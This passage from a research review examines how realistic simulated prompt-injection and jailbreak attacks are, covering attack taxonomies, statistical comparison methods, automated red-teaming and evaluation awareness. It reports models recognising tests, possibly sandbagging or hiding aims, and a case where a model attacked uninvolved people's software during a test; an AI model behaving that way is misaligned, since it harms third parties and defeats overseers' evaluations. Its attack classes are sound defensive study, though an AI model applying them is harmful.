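*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) contains the largest comparison of research attacks with attacks by people facing a defence. It introduces PIAtlas, which classifies injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the attack's goal or how the text reaches the model. Each of its six classes corresponds to something an attacker can change while asking for the same action, and one attack can belong to several classes.

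Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks (standard collections of test attacks) and a random sample of 4,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject. Its labels for 300 of these closely matched the ones the first author had assigned independently. The researchers also classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | Competition templates | Disclosed incidents |
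|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% | 13 of 13 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, by imitating the format of a trusted message | 35% | 76% | 5 of 13 |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is, by encoding, translating or rewording it | 5% | 69% | 1 of 13 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as authority or urgency | 29% | 67% | 2 of 13 |
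| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a role or a fictional world | 14% | 4% | 2 of 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% | 2 of 13 |

Competitors' attacks used source spoofing and social engineering about twice as often as the benchmark attacks, and obfuscation more than ten times as often. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks neglect the methods people turn to when they face a defence.

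The benchmarks researchers commonly use to test defences for agents cover fewer attack classes than the combined figures suggest. AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn each use only two to four of the classes to any extent, and none contains scenario framing. Nearly all the attacks in ASB and InjecAgent are direct instructions, with or without a spoofed source. A defence could do well on either benchmark without being tested against the other four classes.

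The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers combined the benchmarks. ASB supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates, many of which differ only in the name of a tool, and it contains no social engineering or obfuscation. Without ASB, the share of benchmark templates with social engineering rises from 29 to about 52 per cent, much closer to the competitors' 67 per cent. Obfuscation rises only from 5 to about 9 per cent, so that difference depends less on whether ASB is included.

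It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from facing a live defence. The competition involved one email assistant, and some of its defences were classifiers that inspected incoming text, which gave entrants a particular reason to disguise their attacks. The study compares two groups of attacks and does not follow the same attackers before and after a defence appears. Damianakis and Psounis say researchers should repeat the comparison with other competitions.

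The disclosed incidents resemble the benchmarks more than they resemble the competition. Only one of the 13 used obfuscation, as did a documented variant of another. A tester who compared benchmarks with the competition would therefore decide that they need far more obfuscation, but would see little need for it after comparing them with the incidents. Thirteen cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are skewed towards systems connected to tools. Many of the attacks also depended on delivery, such as hiding text in a part of a page that people do not see, and PIAtlas deliberately leaves delivery out.

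Chang and colleagues do include such features, classifying each injection by nine properties, including whether its source is trusted, whether a user can see it and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Each property has two possible values, so the 36 pairs of properties give 144 combinations. Nine benchmarks together left about 19 of these (13 per cent) untested. The researchers then varied 40 cases from AgentDojo to fill in missing types, and some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had not.

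### Two readings of crude attacks

Most injections that researchers find in the field are readable and simple, and many are copied, while many attacks in research papers need a program to optimise them. One reading is that the research attacks exaggerate the present danger. If so, a test meant to estimate how often harm occurs now should consist largely of crude attacks, and a defence that stops only those is still worth having. Zhang and colleagues accept that an optimised attack might get past a detector built for human-readable injections, but argue that such a detector remains valuable against what people actually send.

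The other reading is that attackers use no more skill than they need. Google attributes the low sophistication it found to attackers weighing effort against reward. Injections used to seem difficult, and a hijacked AI system often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate their work. If so, today's crude attacks are a poor guide to the attacks a stronger defence would face.

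Unit 42 found a case that fits this second reading. In December 2025 it reported that a page advertising a scam product contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in many different ways and apparently meant to get the advertisement past an AI reviewer. The attacker stood to make money and evidently expected the advertisement to be checked. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real advertisement checker. Most of the injections it recorded were simpler, and 85.2 per cent of the methods for overcoming a model's safeguards were social engineering.

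Attackers can match their effort to a defence only if they learn whether their attacks work, and many probably don't. A rejected job applicant, for example, seldom finds out whether a hidden sentence in their application affected the screening software. On the web, models rarely obeyed injections when Khodayari and colleagues tested them. Yet among pages with injections that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then. Some attacks may be crude because they take almost no effort and nobody checks whether they work.

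Trends over time do not yet show which of these explanations is correct. In the longer-running résumé dataset, the share with hidden injections was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent before 2024, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the practice. But the measured share would also have fallen if some applicants had found ways to hide text that the detector misses.

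There is enough evidence to say that crude injections are common, and the field studies found no optimised ones. But the searches may have missed skilled attackers, because they were best at finding familiar phrases and visibly suspicious text. Testers therefore have reason to keep field attacks and competition attacks in separate reference sets. Field attacks are the better guide to what a system receives now, and competition attacks are the better guide to what people try once something blocks them. The mix of attacks in the field set can also go out of date as soon as the developer acts on it. If the company with the mail agent installs a filter that stops plainly worded injections, last year's log will overstate the share of plainly worded attacks among those that still reach the agent.

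## Measuring whether two sets of attacks differ

Once testers have a reference set, they can check whether the simulated and real attacks might have come from the same source. Reading the two sets side by side is a sensible start, but a reader who already knows which is which will find differences between almost any two sets of texts. A fairer test is whether a classifier can identify the origin of attacks it has never seen.

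### Training a classifier to tell them apart

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The tester pools equal numbers of real and simulated attacks, labels each with its origin, shuffles them and sets part of the pool aside. The tester then trains a classifier on the rest to predict the labels and measures its accuracy on the items set aside. If both sets came from the same distribution, the classifier would have nothing to learn and would be right about half the time.

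Suppose the tester holds out 200 items, half of each kind, and the classifier labels 122 of them correctly, or 61 per cent. If the sets did not differ, the standard error of the accuracy would be √(1/(4 × 200)) = 0.035. The accuracy is 0.11 above the 0.5 expected by chance, or about 3.1 standard errors. Luck alone would produce an accuracy at least that high about once in a thousand tests.

A classifier can reach 61 per cent accuracy in different ways. For example, 22 per cent of the stand-ins might carry an obvious mark while the rest are indistinguishable from real attacks. A classifier that called only the marked ones simulated would be right about every real attack and 22 per cent of the stand-ins, which averages 61 per cent. A faint difference running through all the stand-ins could produce the same accuracy. In the first case the tester can throw out the marked items, but in the second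 the whole set needs work. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the items the classifier labelled most confidently, and at the features it relied on, to see where the sets differ.

A classifier that fails to beat chance is weaker evidence, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the classifier's true accuracy is 55 per cent, a test with 200 held-out items will detect the difference only about 41 per cent of the time at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 1,000 items, this rises to about 94 per cent. Real attacks are often too scarce for that. If half of the roughly 140 résumés with explicit injections are used for training, only 70 remain to compare with 70 simulated ones, and the chance of detecting the same difference is about 32 per cent. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) calls the method unsuitable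 for small data sets for this reason. A more flexible classifier can detect subtler differences, but it needs more training items, which leaves fewer for the test.

Copies make a test look larger than it is, and injections from the web, as described earlier, are mostly copies. If the 200 held-out items were ten copies each of 20 templates, and the classifier gave every copy of a template the same label, the test would have only 20 independent items. The standard error would be 0.11, and 61 per cent accuracy would be only one standard error above chance. The tester should also keep all copies of a template on the same side of the split, because otherwise the classifier can score well by memorising them.

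Running the test on two samples that ought to match shows how often it finds a false difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried their test on papers from a machine-learning conference. It distinguished papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning essentially every time, and found a difference between two samples of Bayesian papers in only 0.2 per cent of trials. A tester can do the same check by splitting the reference set in half and comparing the halves. It also helps to compare two reference sets. If a classifier can separate web injections from competition entries as easily as it separates the stand-ins from either, then a difference between the stand-ins and one real collection is only weak evidence that the stand-ins are unrealistic.

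### Realistic but narrow

Accuracy alone does not show whether the stand-ins look unlike real attacks or resemble too few of them. Single scores for image generators had the same problem, so *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) uses two. Precision is the share of generated items that fall within the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real items that fall within the region occupied by generated ones.

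To estimate these regions, a program first turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items lie close together. It then draws a sphere around each item, reaching to that item's k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. The spheres around real items together make up the real region, and those around generated items make up the generated region.

Suppose, for example, that a single number describes each attack and k is 1. Nine real attacks form three clusters, (0, 1, 2), (10, 11, 12) and (20, 21, 22). A tester writes nine simulated attacks, evenly spaced from 10 to 12. Every simulated attack is close to a real one, so precision is 100 per cent. Only the three real attacks in the middle cluster are close to a simulated one, so recall is 33 per cent. A classifier that labelled everything near the middle cluster as simulated would be right about all nine simulated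 attacks and six of the nine real ones, for an accuracy of 83 per cent. Someone who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the simulated attacks were unrealistic and rewrite them, when the set needs more attacks like those in the other two clusters.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found this pattern in a generator of faces. When they heavily restricted its variation, it produced convincing but similar faces, scoring high on precision and low on recall. Two other versions did about equally well on a popular measure that gives a single score, although nearly all the faces from one version were low quality.

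Recall can be misleadingly high, however. The tester in the example could discard all nine stand-ins and copy only two real attacks, those at 0 and 22. Each is the other's nearest neighbour, so the spheres around them are large enough to contain all nine real attacks, and precision and recall are both 100 per cent. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes this trick. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes a replacement for recall that draws the spheres around the real items and counts how many contain a generated one. By that measure, the two copied attacks cover fewer than half of the nine. The measure estimates coverage, but only of attacks in the reference set.

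None of these measures shows whether the stand-ins fall into the clusters in the right proportions. If 90 of 100 stand-ins fell in the middle cluster and five in each of the other two, precision and recall could both be perfect, but the average attack success rate would still need reweighting. The scores also depend on k, because a larger k makes the spheres larger and raises both scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used a k of 3 with 50,000 images in each set, far more examples than most collections of real attacks can supply. Scoring one half of the reference set against the other would give the tester a realistic idea of how high the stand-ins could score.

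### What the embedding treats as similar

All of these distances depend on the embedding. Suppose half of the real attacks try to steal invoices and half try to delete calendar entries, with half of each kind written in English and half in Zulu. The simulated attacks pursue both aims, but only in English. If the embedding places a text next to its translation, every real attack has a simulated one nearby and recall is 100 per cent. If the embedding instead reflects which letters and words a text contains, the Zulu attacks lie far from every simulated attack and recall is 50 per cent.

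The better answer depends on the claim. The first embedding is better for finding out which kinds of damage a test covers, and the second is more useful for testing a filter that searches for suspicious wording. Damianakis and Psounis faced a similar choice when they sorted attacks by how they were constructed rather than by what they aimed to do.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that embeddings from a late layer of an image classifier worked considerably better than embeddings from its intermediate layers, presumably because the intermediate ones put more weight on the exact position of things in the picture. Switching to a different classifier changed little. Attack texts may not behave the same way, so it is safer to compute the scores with several embeddings and be suspicious of a conclusion that holds for only one of them.

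The classifier test doesn't require choosing an embedding in advance, because the classifier can learn its own. But it will learn whatever separates the two sets most easily, whether or not that difference matters.

### Two ways to misread a comparison

A detectable difference between real and simulated attacks may be only a difference in formatting. If a tester copies real injections from web pages with their stray markup, and has a language model write the simulated ones as clean paragraphs, a classifier could reach 100 per cent accuracy by looking for the markup. Simulated network traffic has had similar artefacts, which a later section describes. Stanford AIMS Lab uses a term from educational testing, construct-irrelevant variance, for systematic differences in a score that are unrelated to what the test is meant to measure.

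Testers can check whether a suspect feature, such as formatting, matters by running the attacks against the model with and without it. If the success rate stays the same, the feature probably doesn't matter for that model, even if a classifier can easily spot it. This is safer than stripping the formatting from both sets and running the classifier again, because some prompt injections work by imitating the format of a trusted message, and removing the format may disable the attack.

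Conversely, attacks that look alike can work differently. Suppose the simulated and real attacks are indistinguishable as text, and each set succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The developer then changes the agent so that it treats text from web pages as untrusted. The simulated attacks' success rate falls to 5 per cent, but the real attacks' rate falls only to 35 per cent. The simulated attacks evidently relied on the agent confusing a web page with its user, while most of the real attacks exploited something else, perhaps a user request that invited the agent to follow the page's instructions. Comparing the attack texts could not have revealed this, because the difference lay in the circumstances and in the model's response.

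In the extreme case, a tester who reuses last month's real attacks as the simulated ones will get perfect scores for precision and recall. But when a new defence blocks those attacks, the people who wrote them may try something else, which the copies won't reflect.

### When the model under test can tell

A model under test can act as the classifier by recognizing that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is a fidelity problem because something in the test differs noticeably from real use. Testers usually place the attack in a simulated setting, with an invented user, company and set of files, and any of these can reveal the test even if the attack itself is a faithful copy.

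Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

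Li and colleagues tried 12 more recent models on 746 transcripts, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Some of this performance may reflect what the transcripts were about, since the tests tended to be short questions and the real use tended to be coding sessions. Labelling every agent transcript as real and every chat as a test would score about 0.60 on this collection. The scores also indicate only what the models can recognise when asked directly, and they may notice less during an actual test.

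A tester who compares simulated conversations involving one model with real conversations involving another will partly measure the difference between the two models' writing styles. Li and colleagues took real coding conversations involving six different models and had each model judge whether they came from tests. All six judges rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. On average, they gave a probability of 0.41 that a conversation with that model was a test, compared with 0.60 for a Gemini model. The choice of model in the conversation explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. Replacing as many as the last nine messages with the judge's own did not remove the effect.

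Researchers can also check whether a model's activations differ between test prompts and real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports training a simple classifier on the activations of six models. In every model, the classifier separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The model may not act on the information that the classifier extracts.

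Models also raise the possibility of a test without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Measuring how well the model tells tests from real use also requires the rate in real use. If it raised the possibility in 75 per cent of real tasks, it would barely be telling the two apart, whereas a rate of 5 per cent would mean it was doing so very well.

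In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to rate real coding sessions, it sometimes confidently labelled them as tests. But when they gave Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller Claude model harmful requests from real users and didn't ask about tests, the models mentioned a possible test only about 1 per cent of the time.

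### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves 2 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real use. If tests and real use are otherwise alike, the misbehaviour rate will be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 per cent in tests and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 per cent in real use. The gap of 6.4 percentage points is the difference in suspicion, 0.8, multiplied by the difference in behaviour, 8 points, so there is no gap if either difference is zero.

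A model that recognises a simulation might be more careful because it expects someone to read the transcript or, in the worst case, to conceal its aims until after release. It might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. It can also behave worse if it concludes that nothing in a simulation can do any harm.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real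 people, so a belief that it was in a simulation cannot explain all of its behaviour. The paper recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A model that would refuse a harmful request in any setting will also refuse it in a test it recognises. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of Anthropic's published safety assessment of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during automated audits and judged that the sense of being in a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without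 that information, readers cannot tell in which direction to correct the results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model behaves as its developers intend, because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Filtering out unrealistic tests

Testers can also try to make the simulation more convincing. Much of this work uses Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. According to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, one model plays the user and simulates the tools, the target model responds, and a third model scores the transcript.

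Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter. Another model checks each message from the simulated user or tools before the target sees it, and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. The filter is meant to remove avoidable clues that the scenario is a test, such as tool results that contradict each other or an obviously planted temptation, but it has to keep the clues that the scenario requires. For example, a test of what a model does with unusual authority has to give it that authority, even if that looks suspicious. Anthropic acknowledges that this boundary is often unclear, so the filter sometimes blocks too much or too little.

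Anthropic also rewrote the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and background and moving the temptations later in the conversation. On Claude models, targets said they were being tested less often after each change. The median reduction was 37.2 per cent with the filter alone, 21.7 per cent with the rewritten scenarios alone, and 47.3 per cent with both. These are relative reductions, so using both would lower a rate of 30 per cent to about 16 per cent. Anthropic expected unspoken recognition to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

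As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had probably missed the temptation because it was now buried among ordinary details. A more realistic test can therefore record less misbehaviour only because it offers fewer noticeable chances to misbehave.

Kissane and colleagues measured realism by showing a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real coding session, and asking which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so audits indistinguishable from real use would score about 50 per cent. The order of the transcripts may affect the judge's choice, so testers should show each pair in both orders.

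In five scenarios that tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible task, the average win rate was 4.6 per cent when Petri generated everything. It rose to 32.8 per cent when the model playing the user could draw on system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tools and code from real systems. This was also higher than the win rate with the realism filter. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, Petri can now run audits with a model's actual system prompt and surrounding software.

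The large gain in realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. That is some evidence of invariance, but the judge still identified the audit in about two-thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is in real use, and these audits were far from realistic enough to make a model that certain.

Better materials also don't make a strange scenario realistic. When the audit threatened a model with shutdown and gave it a way to prevent this, the win rate stayed near zero even with real prompts and code. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0 per cent, and then adding the real materials raised it to 19.3 per cent. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar result for chat. Single messages became more realistic, but whole conversations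 remained as easy to identify as before because of their harmful subject matter and unnatural structure.

For simulated attacks, even 50 per cent may be the wrong target. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, the judge tended to pick the harmful conversations as the tests. For the same reason, it would tend to pick a faithful copy of a real attack as the test when comparing it with an ordinary coding session. Testing whether a simulated attack is less convincing than a real one requires comparing it with real attacks of a similar kind, but Kissane and colleagues had only ten real conversations involving misuse or harmful requests in their comparison set.

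## Checking attack prompts written by language models

Attack prompts written by a language model should be the easiest simulated attacks to check, because real jailbreaks are also text. A tester can run both against the same model and score them with the same judge. Studies that come close to doing this have found large gaps between the two, and the way researchers make the prompts explains some of these gaps.

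### From a goal to a set of prompts

Perez and colleagues established the approach in 2022 with the question-writing model described earlier. They first asked it for a list of questions to ask someone. To get more provocative questions, they showed it five earlier ones as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. They also fine-tuned it on these successful questions. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each output and shifts towards whatever scores well.

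A model trained this way tends to find one thing that works and repeat it. To hold it back, the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training minimised

α × (drift from the original model) + (1 − α) × (a loss that rewards offensive replies).

With α at 0.3, the model still settled into the repetitive pattern described earlier. With α at 0.4, its questions were about as provocative and varied as a set written by paid human adversaries. But about 36 per cent of the human questions were offensive in themselves, compared with at most 19 per cent of those from reinforcement learning.

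Newer pipelines start from an explicit list of goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a person states a goal in plain words, such as getting the target to write malware. A large model then lists specific examples of the goal and ways to disguise the request, and writes a marking scheme for the replies. Combining examples with disguises produced 36,220 instructions for training a small attacking model. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge applies the marking scheme. The attacker gets a high reward for a success, a low one for a well-formed attempt that fails, and the lowest for unusable output.

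The trained attackers did better than the untrained model even on goals left out of training, where separate detectors judged success, so they had learned more than how to get high scores from one judge. But the goals all came from an existing testing tool, and one model suggested all the disguises. A real attacker may have a goal that isn't on the list or use a disguise that this model would not suggest.

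### What the process does to the mixture

Prompts can differ in wording and still all ask for the same kind of thing, so removing duplicates isn't enough to prevent repetition. *Active Attacks* (2025) found that several earlier generators, including one with a bonus for novelty, ended up writing prompts in a single category of harm, while its own method reached six of 11 categories. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates choosing goals from writing attacks, and rewards the attacker for departing from its earlier attempts. Both approaches add variety, but a varied set of prompts can still miss what real attackers do.

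Keeping only successful prompts biases the set towards the weaknesses of the model they were tested on. In the student competition that Giarrusso and colleagues ran, success rates ranged from 9.4 per cent for attacks that encoded or obscured the request to 17.2 per cent for the most successful family of attacks. Keeping only the successes would therefore increase the ratio of the most successful family to the encoded or obscured attacks by a factor of 1.8. With another model, the same filter might favour the encoded or obscured attacks.

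In *Siren*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) trained attacker models to imitate the way people jailbreak a model over several messages. They kept only training examples that had succeeded against GPT-4o, an advanced model, reasoning that these would also work on weaker ones. One of the resulting attackers succeeded 90 per cent of the time against Gemini 1.5 Pro, but success against Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, was only about 30 per cent. The researchers also wrote the first few example conversations themselves and used a language model to vary them, so the examples reflect the researchers' idea of how people behave.

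Zhao and Zhang also found that two established methods failed because the attacking model refused to write harmful prompts. The prompts in a set can therefore depend on the safety training of the model that writes them, which is unrelated to what a criminal would try.

Judge error does more damage here than in an ordinary test, because the judge decides which prompts to keep. If 50 of 1,000 prompts really succeed, a judge that catches 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of failures will keep 45 real successes and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the filtered set would be attacks that don't work. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to exploit the judge's errors. Padmakumar and colleagues also warn that an attacker trained against a general content-safety classifier may learn only to elicit profanity.

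### Recombining tactics from real chats

WildTeaming tries to avoid some of this by taking its material from real users. Jiang and colleagues began with two public collections of chats and selected single-turn conversations (one message and one reply) that a moderation tool had flagged. They sent each message to a small model with light safety training and kept the roughly 17,000 that drew a harmful reply. After reading about 200 of these, they listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set for those tactics and new ones, and found about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,700 clusters.

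To build their training data, they had a language model rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven of these tactics, picked at random. Two filters removed rewrites that had gone off topic or become harmless.

The tactics are real but combined at random, whereas a person presumably picks tactics that suit the request and one another. The earlier steps also remove any attack that unfolds over a conversation and any attack that failed on that one small model, perhaps because the model was not capable enough to follow it. A tester could run the classifier test from the previous section on the recombined prompts and the originals to see how much the rewriting changed.

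The recombination works well for finding faults. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded at least once on 79.9 per cent of requests. PAIR, a method in which one model keeps rewriting the request, did so on 78.6 per cent. The difference was larger when the researchers required several distinct successes within 30 tries. Averaged over requirements of one to five successes, WildTeaming's success rate was 60.1 per cent and PAIR's was 44.9 per cent.

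The researchers also used WildTeaming to build WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 training examples that *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) still lists among its datasets. Adding a sample of these to a model's training data cut the success rate of new attacks by the same generator from 71.0 to 1.7 per cent, and that of jailbreak templates written by people from 66.0 to 14.0 per cent. The training therefore helped against human-written attacks too, but a tester who had only the synthetic ones would have overestimated the protection.

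### People against six automated attacks

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human testers with automated attacks on the same defences. The models are old now, but the comparison shows how far automated stand-ins for human attackers can fall short. The tests used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and four defences built on versions of Llama 3. RR and CYGNET disrupt a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT uses the latent-space training described earlier, and DERTA trains the model to break off and refuse partway through a harmful reply.

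Each of the six automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, though two could use the model's internal workings. The combined rate counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded on it. The human attackers were experienced testers who used an ordinary chat, could not see the model's internals, and had up to 30 minutes per attempt. A second tester started afresh if the first only partly succeeded, and another tried again if a reviewer rejected a claimed success.

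| Defence | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (developers' own figure) | 0% (developers' own figure) | 70.4% |

On the three open defences, people succeeded more often than the combined automated attacks, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. CYGNET looked stronger than RR against automated attacks but was weaker against people. This reversal is uncertain because CYGNET is closed and its zero success rates for automated attacks come from its developers' paper, which may have used different standing instructions for the model. Li and colleagues warn against comparing those rates directly with the human results.

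RR and LAT make a cleaner comparison because the same researchers ran all the tests. The automated attacks succeeded on 20 requests against RR and 24 against LAT, a difference that chance could easily produce. Human testers succeeded on 124 against RR and 181 against LAT. The automated results gave almost no basis for choosing between the two, even though LAT was much weaker against these human testers.

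### Turns, time and extra attempts

The human attackers had several advantages over the automated attacks, and their extra attempts are the easiest to allow for. If every request had received three independent attempts, with an average success rate of p per attempt, the overall rate could be at most 1 − (1 − p)³. To reach the human rate, p would have to be at least 22 per cent on RR, where people succeeded on 51.7 per cent of requests, and at least 37 per cent on LAT. Both are far above the combined automated rates of 8.3 and 10.0 per cent, and most requests presumably had fewer than three attempts. For DERTA, p could be as low as 51 per cent, which is below the automated rate of 68.3 per cent, so extra attempts might account for that gap.

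The judging probably didn't favour the human attackers. After human reviewers accepted an attack as successful, an automated judge made the final decision. It could only remove successes, and it rejected between 6 and 12 per cent of those the reviewers had accepted. For the automated attacks, a person checked every reply that the judge flagged.

Time is harder to account for. Successful human attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and testers could send any number of messages and change how random the replies were. Automated attacks also make many attempts, but they stop after a set number of steps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that a person and a program use such different resources for each attempt that rates per attempt are hard to compare. A criminal who badly wants one answer could also spend much longer than 30 minutes on it.

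The number of turns is the most serious confound. About 92 per cent of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, but the automated attacks were all limited to one. The study therefore can't separate human skill from the advantage of having several turns. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a follow-up that limits people to one turn. They claim only that the defences had passed a test that left out the ordinary way of using a chatbot, not that people are better attackers than programs.

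A comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks can mislead even when the same program writes both. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attacker succeeded 35 per cent of the time with one turn and 86 per cent with five, and attributes the gain to gradually steering the conversation. But five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35 per cent chance, would succeed at least once 88 per cent of the time. Real retries would succeed less often because some requests are harder than others, but they could still explain a good part of the gain.

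*MT-JailBench* (2026) splits multi-turn attackers into components, including the strategy, the writing of each message and the rule for when to retry. Two of the attackers it describes restart the conversation with a new approach if the first one fails. A tester who wants to know whether conversation makes attacks more successful has to give the single-turn attacker the same number of fresh starts.

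### What newer automated attackers achieve

Automated attackers can now hold conversations as well. *X-Teaming* (2025) uses several models to plan an attack, write the messages and revise them in response to the target's replies. It reports success rates of 98.1 per cent on DeepSeek V3 and 96.2 per cent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures show that the low automated success rates of 2024 depended heavily on the attacks researchers had chosen. They don't show that programs have caught up with people, because the human testers faced different defences.

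Multi-turn attackers also differ greatly in how often they succeed. Against a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist multi-turn attacks, an earlier automated attacker succeeded 21.4 per cent of the time and X-Teaming 91.8 per cent. A developer who added multi-turn conversations to the test but used only the earlier attacker would have thought the training had mostly worked.

Recorded human jailbreaks are a limited test because they can't adapt to a new model's replies. Li and colleagues published 537 of their testers' successful conversations. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested a defence on these recordings and on live X-Teaming attacks, and attributes the gap between the results to the attacker's ability to adapt, not to the number of turns. Under X-Teaming, the first version of the defence gave harmless replies in only 20 per cent of cases, and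 a version that took account of the whole conversation did so in 45 to 55 per cent. The recorded attacks had already succeeded against other models, so part of the gap may reflect the change of target.

High success rates don't make these attackers realistic. The rates often depend on many tries, and some older methods produce nonsense that a person would be unlikely to type. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* found that even the best attacks struggled to exceed a 40 per cent success rate against safety-tuned models when they had to read like natural text and stay within a computing budget. *FERRET* (2026), a multi-turn attacker that can also use images, succeeded in 27.4 per cent of 1,000 human-labelled cases. Automated attacks can therefore overstate some threats and miss others.

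### Predicting one stand-in from another

Human testers are expensive, and so is running a large suite of automated attacks. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) looked for quick tests that would predict the result of such a suite. Their suite combined six attacks, including a collection of human-written templates. For each harmful request, they tried 727 inputs and counted a success if any of them worked. They ran the suite with 300 requests on 33 small open models, for a total of more than seven million attempts.

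The best quick test for ranking models was to make the harmful request outright. This took about a second per request, compared with 29 minutes for the full suite. Plain requests usually worked less than 5 per cent of the time, but the models that complied with them most often were also the ones that the suite broke most often. The rank correlation across model families was 0.94, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

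Measuring such low rates takes many requests. If a model gives in to one plain request in 100, a test of 50 requests will record no successes about 60 per cent of the time. Beyer and colleagues found that with fewer than 50 requests, plain requests ranked models less well than another test that takes little compute, which changes the numbers that represent the request's words inside the model. They also found that plain requests were poor at predicting the actual success rate, although they were better at predicting how models ranked.

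Beyer and colleagues describe what they are predicting as real-world robustness, but what they measured was the result of their own suite. The cheap test can be an excellent guide to the suite and still a poor guide to real attackers. Write r₁ for the correlation between the cheap test and the suite, and r₂ for the correlation between the suite and real attacks. The correlation between the cheap test and real attacks is then only certain to be at least

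r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

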